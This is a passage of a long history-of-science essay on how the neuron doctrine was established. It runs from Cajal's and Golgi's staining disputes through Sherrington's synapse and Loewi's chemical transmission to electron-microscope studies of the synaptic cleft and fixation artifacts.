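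A better test of theory-driven perception is to show the same slide to people with different beliefs. Something like this happened at the Berlin congress of 1889. Kölliker had accepted the reticular theory, and the Swedish histologist Gustav Retzius recalled that both of them "were converted" by Cajal's preparations and went home to work with Golgi's method again. Retzius had failed with the stain before, and got good results only after Cajal sent him the modified recipe. A shortage of good slides seems to have held these two back more than a fixed way of seeing did. But the test was not fair, because Cajal had chosen the slides and set the lenses himself.

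In 1896, Kölliker accepted that nerve cells were separate but still doubted the spines Cajal had seen. He had found their little knobs in young mammals but not in adults, so he concluded that the spines were a stage of growth and the knobs an artifact. He based this on the animals he had examined, and his theory was compatible with either view of the spines.

The best evidence for Mazzarello's reading is the set of neurofibril slides that Bethe lent to Cajal. Cajal had better lenses, but both men examined the same pieces of tissue, and each found support for what he already believed.

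In his last book, from 1933, Cajal wrote that in science "that which is obstinately looked for is usually found", but he did not think this applied to his own work. He had paid special attention to the spines since 1888 and had never seen one fuse with a nerve fiber, and he argued that even the most distracted observer will eventually notice anything frequent and clear. This argument is reasonable against a network as extensive as Golgi's but weak against rare fusions, some of which his own rule about crossings would have led him to ignore.

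## Evidence from outside the stain, 1886 to 1934

More silver chromate slides could not show whether Cajal was overlooking rare fusions. Evidence from other methods could at least show whether the free endings were an artifact of that stain, and some of it predates Cajal's first paper on nerve cells. Bock writes that Wilhelm His and August Forel independently came to doubt the network at about the same time, using different techniques on different tissues.

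### Single cells in the embryo

In October 1886, Wilhelm His, professor of anatomy at Leipzig, reported on human embryos he had stained with hematoxylin. He found that the early nervous system is a mass of independent cells. In his account, each young nerve cell, or neuroblast, then puts out an extension that becomes its axon, so even a fiber as long as a leg comes from one cell. He suggested that anatomists could form a simpler picture of the nervous system if they stopped assuming that a fiber must be continuous with whatever it acts on.

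This supports the doctrine's claim about development. It also meant that anyone who believed in a network had to say when the cells join. But hematoxylin shows thin fibers poorly, which was Golgi's objection.

Cajal later repeated the observation in chick embryos from about the sixtieth hour of incubation, using his reduced silver method, which colors the neurofibrils inside a cell. Early on the third day the neuroblasts are pear-shaped. They then lengthen, and each sends an extension toward the edge of the spinal cord. The extension ends in a widened tip, the growth cone, which Cajal and others had already seen with silver chromate. Silver chromate filled the whole cone, including thin sheets and spines at its edge, while reduced silver colored only a brush of neurofibrils in the middle.

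In an embryo of three and a half days, Ramón y Cajal saw sensory fibers forking and ending freely in the tissue outside the spinal cord. The cells that later wrap the nerve appeared around the fourth day and merely lay against fibers that were already there.

None of this excluded Held's view that the cells fuse later. Held also revived the physiologist Victor Hensen's older idea that embryonic cells stay connected by fine bridges and that nerve fibers form along them. Cajal replied that in his preparations the growth cone always lay outside other cells. That is good evidence about the cone, but he could not have seen a bridge too thin for his microscope to resolve.

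### Damage that stops at a boundary

Forel, professor of psychiatry at Zurich, published his findings in January 1887. As a student in Munich he had learned from Bernhard von Gudden to cut bundles of nerve fibers and see which parts of the brain degenerated. Forel found that the degeneration was sharply limited to the cells whose fibers he had cut. He concluded that each cell is "in contact with, but not in continuity with, its neighbour".

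With this method, the damage shows how far the cell extends, so nobody has to follow a thin fiber to its end. The method bears most directly on the claim about nourishment. If a cell shared its substance freely with its neighbors, its death should kill some of them, or they should keep it alive.

The inference from separate nourishment to separate structure is weaker. Golgi dismissed degeneration as evidence, and Hoche thought that a network could contain separate territories of nourishment. A defender of the network could also have argued that a very narrow bridge between cells lets a signal through but not enough of whatever keeps a fiber alive. Forel's result is therefore strong evidence against wide bridges but much weaker evidence against narrow ones.

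### Two other ways to color a nerve

In 1886 Paul Ehrlich showed that methylene blue colors nerve fibers in living or freshly killed tissue, without silver or a long soak in dichromate. Cajal used the dye to confirm the free endings he had seen with the black reaction. In his 1907 article, translated by Partsalis and colleagues, he added that Retzius and von Lenhossék had also found contacts in invertebrates, the animals on which Apáthy had based his continuous network.

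Methylene blue also gave Cajal an argument against Bethe's view that the net around the cell body connected one cell's fibrils with another's. Cajal said he had seen this net with the dye in 1897, a year before Golgi described it. In some preparations the dye colored only the net, which looked like a membrane pierced by round holes, with no link to the nerve fibers outside it or the fibrils inside.

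But researchers could use the dye without accepting that nerve cells were separate. Dogiel, who used it to confirm the baskets around the Purkinje cells, also described a mesh that joined nerve cells through their protoplasm.

Reduced silver was more useful against the neurofibril theories, because it colored the very threads that Bethe and Apáthy thought carried the signal. Cajal drew four objections from it and from related work:

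- Bethe had described the fibrils in vertebrate cells as independent threads. Reduced silver showed thin cross-links between them, which form a net inside each cell. Cajal thought that Bethe's stain had colored only the thick threads.
- Where a motor fiber ends on a muscle, the fibrils turn back on themselves in loops. If only the fibrils conducted, Cajal argued, the impulse would run around the loop and return to the cell it came from without ever reaching the muscle.
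- The fibrils change with temperature. In a hibernating lizard they bunch into thick cords, and a young rabbit's fibrils altered after six hours at 10°C. Cajal thought that such unstable threads made poor wires.
- Retzius and Marinesco found that the substance around the fibrils continues through the nodes of Ranvier. Bethe had thought it stopped there, which had been his reason for regarding the fibrils as the only possible conductor.

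The argument about the loops is clever, but it holds only if reduced silver stains every fibril. A single unstained thread running from the loop into the muscle would invalidate it. Cajal had just raised a similar objection to Bethe's stain, claiming that it missed thin threads.

His growth cones show another limit of the method. Reduced silver stained only the fibrils in the cone and left the rest clear, so a bridge between two cells would also be invisible if the bridge contained no fibrils. The stain could therefore provide evidence against Apáthy and Bethe's claim that fibrils cross from cell to cell, but not against every possible connection.

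### How a cut nerve grows back

By 1903 the most serious threat to the neuron doctrine came from research on nerve regeneration. According to Cajal, most of the work on nerve regeneration and development published up to that year followed the chain theory, which he called the catenary theory and which held that many cells together form an axon. Its supporters included the zoologists Francis Balfour and Anton Dohrn, and Bethe became its leading champion. Even van Gehuchten, an early ally of Cajal, accepted that axons might form this way.

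According to the theory, cells in an embryo line up in a chain from the spinal cord to the muscle or skin. Pieces of fiber form inside these cells and then join into an axon, and what remains of the cells becomes the Schwann cells that wrap it. Under the same theory, when a nerve is injured, the stump beyond the cut loses its old axons. Its Schwann cells then return to their embryonic state, multiply, form solid strands called bands of Büngner, and make new axons on the spot. These axons may later connect with the stump nearer the spinal cord.

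If this were true, the claim about development would be false, and it would be hard to keep calling the axon part of one cell.

Cajal conceded that some observations fitted the theory. New fibers appeared in transplanted pieces of nerve, and displaced stumps regenerated even when kept apart from the rest of the nerve. In some cases the far stump responded to stimulation when the near one did not.

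He blamed his opponents' mistake mainly on osmic acid, a myelin stain that showed the new fibers only late, when they were already in the far stump and seemed to have formed there.

According to the chain theory, Schwann cells had to multiply and form their strands before any new fiber appeared. If new axons instead grew out of the old ones, they could appear before the strands. Ramón y Cajal could find out which came first by examining cut sciatic nerves, the large nerves of the hind legs, at different intervals after the injury.

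| Time after the cut | What reduced silver showed |
|---|---|
| Start of the second day | Aldo Perroncito, in Golgi's laboratory, sees the first sprouts from the near stump. |
| 52 hours | In a cat, the cut axons have frayed into loose fibrils, and some new fibrils end in rings. |
| 3 days | In a week-old cat, thin fibers without myelin continue from the old ones into the scar and end in swollen tips. In a cat a few weeks old, some have already reached the far stump. |
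| Days 4 to 6 | A capsule containing cell nuclei forms around tips that were bare at first. |
| 3 to 4 months | With an obstacle between the stumps, the far stump has often regenerated, and a loose web of fibers runs around the obstacle. |

Perroncito reported the earliest date for the sprouting. In Cajal's preparations, the sprouts' swollen tips seemed to enter the scar only at the end of the second day or the beginning of the third. Both dates put the sprouting before the Schwann cells multiplied, which contradicts the chain theory.

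In the far stump, the swollen tips of the new fibers pointed away from the spinal cord, and their forks opened in the same direction. This would be expected if the fibers had grown in from the near side and were still advancing. Fibers built in place would not be expected to have growing tips. Cajal's colleague Tello followed the new fibers as far as the muscles, where they rebuilt the old endings.

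Cajal still gave the Schwann cells a role. He thought their strands served as guide tubes and released a substance that attracted the growing axons. This explains why the cells multiply in the far stump, which the chain theory had seemed to explain better.

Perroncito also found that the new fibrils in large, bruised axons often wind in spirals around the old axon without leaving its sheath, which is harder to interpret. Cajal named these structures after Perroncito and regarded them as mostly unproductive, since they only sometimes gave rise to fibers that reached the scar.

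Studies with other stains also concluded that new fibers grow from old ones. Purpura, a pupil of Golgi, studied cut nerves with silver chromate, and Krassin in St. Petersburg used methylene blue. Perroncito's and Purpura's findings were more convincing because both men came from Golgi's circle and could not be suspected of wanting to please Cajal.

Golgi accepted Perroncito's result but said in Stockholm that he did not think it proved that each fiber comes from one particular cell. His reason was that side branches link nerve fibers, including motor fibers, in a very complicated way inside the brain and spinal cord.

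Golgi's reasoning is sound but incomplete. The sciatic nerve is far from the gray matter, where he located his network. If several cells shared a fiber through their side branches, its stump in the leg would still sprout after a cut. He had also never relied on the chain theory, so its failure did not weaken his position. But he had no example of a fiber shared by several cells, and every new fiber that anyone had traced was continuous with a single old one.

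By July 1907 Cajal could name several opponents who had changed their minds, among them Marinesco, Levi and Medea. Dohrn had re-examined ray embryos and given up a view he had defended for a decade. Even Bethe now allowed that the fibers in the scar, and perhaps those in the far stump, might come from the near stump. This is Cajal's own account, from an article against a critic, but a public reversal like Dohrn's would have been difficult to invent.

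### Harrison watches a fiber grow

All of this evidence came from dead tissue. Cajal had to order specimens from animals killed at different times and infer the movement between them. A skeptic could still say that a growth cone on a slide was a stage in the formation of a chain of cells, or a shape that the chemicals had produced.

In 1907 the American zoologist Ross Harrison reported a way to watch nerve fibers grow. He cut small pieces of future spinal cord from frog embryos before any nerve fibers had formed in them. He put each piece in a drop of frog lymph on a glass coverslip, where the lymph clotted, and sealed the coverslip upside down over a hollow in a slide. The cells stayed alive, and he could look at them repeatedly under the microscope. Fibers grew out of them into the clot, each with a tip that kept changing shape as it advanced. He published a fuller account in 1910.

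The clot contained no chain of cells that could have built the fibers and no existing bridges for them to follow. The moving tips also looked like the growth cones that Cajal had described from stained embryos, which makes it very unlikely that those cones were artifacts of either silver stain.

Harrison's cultures are the best evidence in this period for the claim about development because they do not depend on a stain. A defender of the network could still hold Held's position, that a fiber may grow out alone and then fuse with another cell, because the fibers in Harrison's clot had nothing to reach. The cultures also showed only that nerve cells can grow fibers without bridges, so a follower of Hensen could still argue that they use bridges in the embryo.

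### Sherrington's surface of separation

Physiologists studied the question through the behavior of whole reflexes. Brown, Bligh and Garden (2021), in *The Hebb Synapse Before Hebb*, find the word "synapse" in a lecture Charles Sherrington gave to the Royal Society on 1 April 1897. That August, in Toronto, he described the "synapsis" as a place where conduction is "supposed to occur across an intervening substance". He credited the term to Michael Foster, whose physiology textbook also used it that year.

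Sherrington set out his full argument for a boundary in lectures he published in 1906. *Circuits and Synapses* (Thomson, 2021) reprints parts of it. Sherrington began by comparing conduction along a nerve with conduction through a reflex arc, the path from a sense organ through the spinal cord to a muscle. The arc conducts more slowly, tires easily, and is much more sensitive to drugs and lack of oxygen. Its response can continue after the stimulus has stopped. It also conducts in only one direction, while a nerve conducts in both.

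The differences had to come from the part of the arc that lies in gray matter, so Sherrington went through what gray matter contains:

1. Glia are also present in white matter, where conduction shows none of these peculiarities.
2. Cell bodies did not seem to be responsible. Bethe's crab kept its reflexes for a time without them. Nicotine blocks conduction in ganglia where one nerve cell acts on another, but has little effect on the spinal ganglia, which contain cell bodies and no such junctions. Two studies had also found no delay when an impulse passed through a spinal ganglion, though two others had a different result.
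3. The dendrites and axon branches are continuous with ordinary nerve fibers, and he saw little reason to suppose that they conduct in a completely different way.

That left the places where one cell meets the next. Sherrington reasoned that if the two cells do not flow into each other there, a surface must separate them, and "a surface of separation is physically a membrane". A membrane that lets something through in only one direction could explain one-way conduction. He pointed out that the junction between nerve and muscle has some of the same peculiarities in a milder form, and hardly anyone doubted that nerve and muscle are separate cells.

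Bethe did the crab experiment to show that the signal runs through continuous fibrils. Sherrington used the same result to argue that the distinctive features of reflex conduction arise at the boundary between cells rather than in the cell body.

He also tried to measure the delay. He estimated that the path for the reflex that bends a dog's hind leg is about two thirds of a meter long. At 30 meters a second, the speed of conduction in frog nerve, an impulse would take about 22 milliseconds to travel that far, and the muscle would take about 5 more to respond, for a total of 27. The reflex usually took 60 to 120 milliseconds with mild stimuli and about 30 with strong ones, though it once took only 22.

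The shortest measured time is less than Sherrington's estimate for conduction alone, so the estimate must have been too high. He knew that Helmholtz had found faster conduction in warm-blooded animals. Faster conduction accounts for less of the total time, so the extra delay in the spinal cord was probably longer than it appears from Sherrington's figures.

Sherrington then asked what happens during the delay. Some anatomists, including Mathias Duval, thought that nerve cells might move their branches into contact when they became active. Sherrington started a reflex with a moderate stimulus and then suddenly strengthened it. If the cells spent most of the delay making contact, the increase in the response should have come much sooner than the first response, because contact would already have existed. Over 30 trials, the first response began after 48 milliseconds on average and the increase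 after 38. He concluded that the delay occurs in the transmission itself.

In 1908 Florence Buchanan estimated the delay at a single synapse in the frog's spinal cord as 10 to 20 milliseconds, according to Brown and colleagues. Later recordings from single cells lowered the estimate to around a millisecond, but she was right that signals take time to cross from one cell to the next.

None of this proved that the cells were separate. Sherrington allowed that the delay might come from slow conduction in the very fine branches of the gray matter, and Golgi believed that such branches formed a network. Sherrington also relied on anatomy, citing microscopic evidence of separation in vertebrates and the way degeneration stops between cells.

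One-way conduction is harder to fit into a network like Golgi's. Thomson notes that Sherrington also demonstrated in 1897 that impulses can run backward along nerve fibers, so the fibers do not impose the direction. A defender of the network could add valves to it, but a network with a valve wherever one cell's branches meet another's would be almost the same as a set of cells with synapses.

Sherrington allowed exceptions to his conclusion. He accepted that many invertebrate nerve cells might be continuous, and noted that signals travel both ways in the nerve net of a jellyfish. The anatomy was less clear than he implied. Bock points out that Edward Schäfer had examined jellyfish in 1877 and seen no connections between their nerve elements.

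### Loewi's two hearts

In 1906 Cajal could offer only a vague "induction" to explain how a signal crosses from one cell to another. In 1921 the pharmacologist Otto Loewi, working in Graz, found a more definite mechanism in the heart.

Otto Loewi kept two frog hearts beating in salt solution. When he stimulated the vagus nerve of the first, its beat slowed, as expected. He then transferred fluid from it to the second heart, which slowed too. When he instead stimulated the nerve that speeds up the heart, the transferred fluid made the second heart beat faster. No nerve joined the two hearts, so the nerve endings must have caused the release of some substance that could act on its own.

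Loewi's findings in the heart removed one reason for believing in a network by showing that a nerve can act on another cell without being continuous with it. But the heart is muscle, and the dispute was about the contacts between nerve cells, so a defender of the network could accept all his findings and still say that the brain works differently.

Many physiologists who did not believe in a continuous nerve network still thought that signals passed between cells electrically. John Eccles, who had worked under Sherrington, defended this view for nearly two decades. He applied acetylcholine, the substance by which the vagus slows the heart, to a frog's spinal cord. He found no sign that it carried the signal there, and took this to refute chemical transmission in the cord. By the early 1950s he had accepted chemical transmission at some synapses, though not yet for inhibition in the brain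 and spinal cord. Both sides of the argument assumed that the cells were separate.

### Opinion by the time of Cajal's last review

Cajal expected the opposition to outlive him. In 1907 he predicted that Held's version of the network would replace those of Bethe and Apáthy, and that the controversy would shift rather than end. He offered to change sides if anyone showed him one clear, constant fact in favor of the network, however small. He also claimed that if nerve cells turned out not to be separate, he would have to delete only a couple of paragraphs from his books and 180 monographs, because the pathways and cell types he had described would still be there.

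Historians give different dates for the end of the dispute. Partsalis and colleagues write that Cajal's long reply to Apáthy, published in 1908, in effect ended the renewed campaign against the doctrine. Yet in 1933 Cajal still thought it necessary to publish a book-length review of the evidence, *Neuron Theory or Reticular Theory?*, and Bock quotes a verdict that this book "finally laid to rest the issue". Even after Cajal died in October 1934, a few anatomists, such as Jan Boeke in the Netherlands and Philipp Stöhr the younger in Germany, went on describing continuous nets, especially at the ends of the nerves that supply the internal organs.

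Guillery writes in *Early electron microscopic observations of synaptic structures in the cerebral cortex* that the neuron doctrine was already widely accepted when the electron microscope arrived. He sees its main purpose as practical, to let scientists analyze the nervous system in terms of its parts, and by then it was serving that purpose well. A theory can be useful in this way without being right about every junction, so the doctrine's success was some evidence that neurons are separate cells, but it did not replace direct observation of the boundaries between them.

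Nobody had seen a gap between nerve cells. The evidence for the doctrine's claim about development was strong by 1910, and degeneration and one-way conduction both suggested some kind of boundary between cells, but none of this showed that a space separated them. Cajal pictured surfaces that touch. Sherrington inferred a surface between cells, which does not require a gap, although some later accounts say that he named the gap. Loewi's substance had to get from the nerve to the muscle, but his experiment could not show how far it traveled. The evidence available in 1934 fitted two membranes pressed together as well as two membranes with fluid between them, and nobody could rule out an occasional bridge too thin to see with a light microscope.

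## Electron microscopy and the synaptic cleft

By 1934 the disagreement had narrowed to distances of a few tens of nanometers, about a tenth of the smallest distance a light microscope can resolve. An electron microscope can resolve them because electrons have a much shorter wavelength than light. At 80,000 volts, a common setting for tissue, the wavelength is about 0.004 nanometers, compared with 550 for green light. Magnetic lenses focus less well than glass ones, so no electron microscope comes near resolving details as small as the electron's wavelength. In a stained slice of brain, though, it can separate details about 2 nanometers apart. A gap or a bridge between two nerve cells should be visible at that scale if it survives the preparation.

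### From a brain to an electron image

The beam needs a vacuum, in which the water in fresh tissue would boil away, and it can pass through only a very thin slice. Korogod, Petersen and Knott (2015), in *Ultrastructural analysis of adult mouse neocortex comparing aldehyde perfusion with cryo fixation*, describe a typical way to prepare a mouse brain:

1. They pump two aldehydes, glutaraldehyde and paraformaldehyde, through the heart of an anesthetized mouse. The chemicals reach the brain through its blood vessels and fix it by linking its proteins together.
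2. An hour later they remove the brain and cut it into slices 70 micrometers thick.
3. The slices spend 80 minutes in osmium tetroxide, which reacts with the fats in membranes, and 40 minutes in uranyl acetate. Both leave heavy metal behind.
4. Alcohol of increasing strength replaces the water, and liquid resin replaces the alcohol.
5. The resin hardens, and a glass or diamond knife can then cut sections well under 100 nanometers thick.

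Heavy atoms in the section deflect many of the electrons that pass near them. An aperture below the section stops the deflected electrons, so places rich in metal look dark. An electron micrograph therefore shows where osmium and uranium have settled, much as a slide stained with the black reaction shows where silver chromate has settled. But osmium and uranium mark the membranes of every cell in the section, whereas silver chromate fills a few cells and leaves the rest invisible.

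A thin section also has a small version of the thick section's problem, because the image flattens its whole depth into one plane. Two membranes appear as separate lines only if they stand nearly upright in the section. If they lean, each line smears sideways, and the gap between them disappears when

sin(tilt) = width of gap / thickness of section

A 20-nanometer gap between membranes disappears at a tilt of about 19 degrees in a section 60 nanometers thick, and at about 12 degrees in one 100 nanometers thick. Tilt can make separate membranes look fused, but not the reverse.

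### The first synapses under the electron beam

The American microscopist J. David Robertson, working at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was one of the first to try. In *Ultrastructure of Two Invertebrate Synapses* (1953), he studied junctions between giant nerve fibers, mainly in the crayfish but also in the squid. He chose invertebrates because he wanted to combine the pictures with physiological experiments. He fixed the tissue with formalin, osmium or both, and embedded it in plastic. After locating the junction with a light microscope, he cut sections about 100 nanometers thick, dissolved out the plastic and coated the tissue lightly with chromium.

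Robertson found that the receiving fiber pushes short processes through the sheaths toward the other fiber, and that a film about 30 nanometers thick seems to surround each process completely. This counted against the suspicion, which he knew some people still held, that neurofibrils or the cell substance itself ran across the junction. In places the film had peeled away from the material on both sides, which persuaded him that it was a real structure. The fluid interiors of the two fibers were about 60 nanometers apart, the thickness of two films.

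In many places the two films looked like a single membrane of double thickness, and in others they were up to several hundred ångströms (a few tens of nanometers) apart. He thought the preparation had probably caused the separation, and wrote that nobody could yet say for certain whether the gap exists in living tissue.

His film was three or four times as thick as the membranes others measured soon afterward, so it may have included more than one layer, or the chromium may have thickened it. His doubt about the gap was also reasonable because, as physiologists later found, current passes directly between the two cells at this crayfish junction, and at such junctions the membranes lie much closer together than at a chemical synapse.

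In 1954 George Palade and Sanford Palay briefly reported on junctions between nerve cells and between nerve and muscle. The following year Eduardo De Robertis and Stanley Bennett published measurements from frog ganglia and earthworm nerve cords fixed with osmium. They found that each cell had its own membrane, 7 to 10 nanometers thick, and that a space of 10 to 15 nanometers separated the two membranes. The sending side contained many round sacs, 20 to 50 nanometers across, which they named synaptic vesicles.

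De Robertis and Bennett made two other observations that bear on the neurofibril theories. In the frog, fine filaments ran toward the junction inside the sending fiber but stopped short of it. In the earthworm, one of the animals in which Apáthy had traced his continuous fibrils, some long vesicles appeared to poke through holes in the sending cell's membrane. These holes opened into the space between the cells, not into the next cell. The vesicles might have been emptying, or the osmium might have damaged the membrane, but neither explanation supports Apáthy's fibrils.

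Mammalian brain was harder to preserve because osmium penetrates it slowly and the cells deteriorate before it reaches them. According to a National Academy of Sciences memoir of Palay (2024), he solved this by injecting osmium into the fourth ventricle, a fluid-filled space at the back of a rat's brain. Some motor cells and part of the cerebellum lie close to the ventricle's surface, so the osmium reached them quickly. In 1955 Palay and Palade used this tissue to describe the inside of the nerve cell, including the long filaments that, clumped together, were probably the neurofibrils seen with silver stains.

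In 1956 Palay published the first detailed account of synapses in the mammalian nervous system, the study he was proudest of, according to the memoir. As in the frog, each synapse had two complete membranes, a cleft of about 20 nanometers between them, and vesicles in the axon ending.

George Gray, at University College London, extended this to the rat's cerebral cortex in 1959. He fixed the tissue with osmium and added phosphotungstic acid, another heavy-metal stain, which darkened the material along the membranes. He distinguished two types of synapse. In type 1, the cleft is about 30 nanometers wide and the dark layer is much thicker on the receiving side. In type 2, the cleft is about 20 nanometers wide and the layers on the two sides are closer in thickness. Many of the type 1 synapses were on dendritic spines, the outgrowths that Golgi had dismissed and Cajal had defended since 1888.

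### What the membranes, cleft and vesicles establish

In these pictures, two membranes separate the axon from the dendrite, so the cells are not continuous at these junctions. If they shared cytoplasm, as cells do in a syncytium, the membrane would have an opening joining their interiors, and these synapses have none. Sherrington had argued that there must be a surface between the cells, and the pictures show two, one belonging to each cell.

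The neuron doctrine would still have been true if Cajal's cells had touched, with no cleft between them. The cleft mattered more to the question of how signals cross. An electric current leaks away into a fluid-filled gap unless the cells have some special way to prevent it, but a chemical can diffuse across 20 nanometers in a tiny fraction of a millisecond.

The vesicles lie on one side of the junction, so its direction is visible in a still picture. This arrangement fits Sherrington's one-way conduction and suggests where the substance that carries the signal is stored. The pictures alone could not show that the vesicles release this substance. But physiologists had just found that the signal from nerve to muscle arrives in small packets of roughly equal size, and a vesicle was an obvious candidate for the source of each packet.

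A single thin section can miss a bridge between two cells that lies just above or below it. A contact 300 nanometers across spans five sections of 60 nanometers, so a microscopist has to follow it through all five to rule out a bridge there. Even then, the same two cells could fuse somewhere else. The early studies also covered very few synapses.

Cajal saw nerve fibers end freely, but he could have missed bridges between cells that were too thin for his microscope to show. An electron microscope could show such a bridge if a section passed through it. Finding one would have supported the network theory, so each well-cut synapse without a bridge counted against it.

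### Whether the cleft could be an artifact

Brain tissue loses its oxygen, its water and some of its fats, and takes up metal and plastic, before it is photographed in an electron microscope. A critic could reasonably suspect that this treatment created the synaptic cleft. Golgi had already shown that a larger gap, which Henle described at the surface of the cerebellum, was an artifact of tissue preparation.

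The fixatives also have different faults. Osmium preserves membranes well but lets some of the dissolved protein wash out. Potassium permanganate, which John Luft introduced in 1956, shows membranes very sharply but loses filaments and much other protein, so a cleft that looks empty after permanganate may have lost its contents. Aldehydes hold proteins in place within minutes but do little to fats, which osmium then has to fix. Korogod and colleagues cite a study of the frog nerve-muscle junction in which chemical fixation, unlike freezing, failed to stop vesicles from fusing with the cell membrane. *A canine brain bank for comparative neuroscience and brain aging research* describes disrupted layers of myelin as a well-known artifact of ordinary aldehyde fixation.

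In the 1970s Harold Hillman and Peter Sartory argued that the paired dark lines microscopists see in cell membranes are an artifact. They reasoned that knives cut cells at every angle, so the spacing between the lines should vary a great deal, yet published pictures show almost the same spacing every time.

Microscopists often see smeared membranes but measure only the clear ones. For the synaptic cleft, geometry would make the spacing in the clear images nearly uniform anyway. Tilt makes a gap look wider, but according to the tilt formula, a 20-nanometer gap in a 60-nanometer section can appear only about 6 percent wider before the lines of its two membranes smear into each other.

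The space between cells away from the synapse posed a more serious problem. Electron micrographs showed cells packed together with hardly any fluid between them, but measurements in living brains suggested that this fluid filled about a fifth of the tissue. *Brain Extracellular Space* (2017) also gives a figure of about 20 percent, based on experiments that track how small molecules spread through the tissue. Some early electron microscopists admitted that their fixation must be at fault if the physiologists were right.

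### Freezing instead of fixing

Anton van Harreveld, a physiologist at the California Institute of Technology, tried to stop the tissue from changing by freezing it almost at once. In *A Study of Extracellular Space in Central Nervous Tissue by Freeze-Substitution*, Van Harreveld, Crowell and Malhotra (1965) pressed the cerebellum of white mice against a polished silver mirror at about −207°C. They then left the tissue for two days at −85°C in acetone containing osmium. The acetone slowly replaces the ice while the osmium fixes the structure, and at that temperature water is unlikely to move between compartments.

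One study compared cerebellum frozen within 30 seconds of the heart stopping with cerebellum frozen after eight minutes without oxygen. The quickly frozen tissue had ample space between the thin axons of the granule cells. After eight minutes, most of that space was gone, and neighboring axons were pressed together or separated only by narrow clefts. Lack of oxygen could therefore crowd the axons together without any fixative in the living tissue. A brain fixed through its blood vessels also loses its oxygen supply shortly before the fixative takes effect.

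At the synapse, however, Van Harreveld and colleagues found that the frozen cerebellum still had a cleft of "the usual width", 25 to 30 nanometers. Golgi had made the same comparison with Henle's gap, but that gap vanished when he hardened the cerebellum without shrinking it.

Acetone might have opened up the spaces between axons. In *Demonstration of Extracellular Space by Freeze-Drying in the Cerebellar Molecular Layer*, van Harreveld and Malhotra removed the ice by drying the frozen tissue at −79°C instead of using acetone. They again found space between the axons after quick freezing, and none when freezing was delayed by eight minutes. Glutaraldehyde gives inconsistent results even within one brain. According to *The Magnitude of the Extracellular Space in Electron Micrographs*, by van Harreveld and Steiner, brains perfused with it have more space near the surface than deep down, probably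 because tissue near the surface can take up the fluid around the brain.

### How much changes under freezing

Korogod and colleagues repeated the comparison in adult mouse cortex with modern equipment. Within 90 seconds of killing the animal, they froze pieces of cortex about 200 micrometers thick under high pressure, which hinders ice crystal growth. They compared these with cortex fixed by pumping aldehydes through the heart.

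| Measurement | Frozen | Chemically fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of volume between cells | 15.4% | 2.5% |
| Share of volume in astrocytes, a type of glial cell | 7.4% | 14.4% |
| Synapses per cubic micrometer | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Distance from a synapse's edge to the nearest other membrane | 166 nm | 53 nm |
| Synapses on spines with astrocyte branches around them | 34% | 62% |

Chemical fixation shrank the volume of the cortex by about 30 percent. The cortex lost 16 percent of its thickness and 18 percent of its length from front to back, but its width did not measurably change. This shrinkage explains most of the difference in synapse density. The same number of synapses in 70 percent of the volume would be 43 percent denser, and Korogod and colleagues found them to be 38 percent denser.

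Comparing the two percentages understates the loss of space between cells, because chemical fixation also shrinks the cortex. Of every 100 parts of frozen tissue, about 15 are space. Chemical fixation shrinks those 100 parts to about 70, of which fewer than 2 are space, so roughly nine-tenths of the original space is lost. Astrocytes probably took up much of the fluid from this space, as they do when the brain runs short of oxygen.

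Frozen and chemically fixed synapses had the same number of vesicles within 150 nanometers of the sending cell's membrane, but the frozen ones had about three and a half times as many within 30 nanometers. In chemically fixed tissue, many of the vesicles closest to the membrane had either emptied or moved away from it.

Gray's two types of synapse were indistinguishable in frozen tissue, because all the vesicles were round and the dark layers looked equally thick on both sides. In chemically fixed tissue, the vesicles at type 2 synapses, which usually inhibit the next cell, were oval, about 41 by 28 nanometers. To find out which step made them oval, Korogod and colleagues fixed some tissue with aldehydes and then froze it. The oval vesicles reappeared, so the aldehydes had caused them, not the drying or the resin.

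Inhibitory and excitatory synapses do still differ. Aldehydes distort the vesicles of inhibitory synapses but not those of excitatory ones, and microscopists have used this distortion for decades to tell the two apart. An artifact can therefore be reliable evidence about a cell even when it misrepresents the cell's shape.

Ice crystals damage frozen tissue below a depth of 10 to 20 micrometers, which makes freezing useless for large pieces of brain. The frozen tissue also kept only 15 percent extracellular space, less than the 18 to 22 percent that physiologists measured in rat cortex, possibly because it went ninety seconds without oxygen. Korogod and colleagues then froze some living brain slices and fixed others chemically. Both treatments preserved similar amounts of space near the surface of the slice, where ice had done no damage. This suggests that a perfused brain loses space more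 because its blood supply is interrupted than because of the aldehydes themselves.

In all these comparisons, the synapses still had two membranes with a cleft between them. Chemical fixation almost closed the ordinary spaces between cells, while the cleft stayed open. The main error was to make separate cells appear to touch, whereas fixation that pulled synaptic membranes apart would be expected to widen other gaps too. Something probably holds the two membranes of a synapse at a fairly constant distance.

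### The width and contents of the cleft

The published widths vary by a factor of about three:

| Source | Tissue | Preparation | Cleft |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Robertis and Bennett, 1955 | Frog ganglia, earthworm nerve cord | Osmium | 10–15 nm |
| Palay, 1956 | Rat brain | Osmium | about 20 nm |
| Gray, 1959 | Rat cerebral cortex | Osmium, phosphotungstic acid | about 20 or 30 nm, by type |
| Van Harreveld and colleagues | Mouse cerebellum | Rapid freezing | 25–30 nm |
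| DeFelipe | Synapses in general | Review | about 10–20 nm |

Some of the variation in cleft width is real, because synapses differ, and some probably comes from where each person placed the edges of the cleft. If two membranes are each 8 nanometers thick, a cleft that measures 20 nanometers between their facing surfaces measures 28 from the middle of one membrane to the middle of the other. Tissue that lost 30 percent of its volume evenly would shrink by about 11 percent in each direction, which would narrow a 20-nanometer cleft by only about 2 nanometers.

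The cleft contains material that appears as fine grains and filaments in a micrograph of mouse cerebellum in the online atlas SynapseWeb. Ordinary sections are poor evidence about the shape of this material because heavy metals can clump and dehydration can make proteins collapse onto one another.

Cryo-electron microscopy avoids both problems. The microscopist freezes a thin specimen so fast that the water turns to glass instead of forming crystals, and photographs it still frozen, without stain, alcohol or resin. All the contrast comes from the specimen's own atoms, so the images are faint. In cryo-electron tomography, the microscopist also tilts the specimen to a series of angles, and a computer combines the images into a three-dimensional volume. This is especially useful for vesicles, because ordinary thin sections often have too little depth resolution to sort them into groups, as *Studying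 zebrafish nervous system structure and function in health and disease* points out.

In 2005 Benoît Zuber and colleagues cut frozen, unstained sections of rat hippocampus and found the cleft densely filled with regularly spaced protein complexes. Five years later Rubén Fernández-Busnadiego and colleagues used cryo-electron tomography on nerve endings isolated from the brain. According to Korogod and colleagues' summary of that study, vesicles crowded against the sending cell's membrane and were scarcest 50 to 70 nanometers behind it. After stimulation they were scarcest at the membrane, as one would expect if the nearest vesicles had just released their contents.

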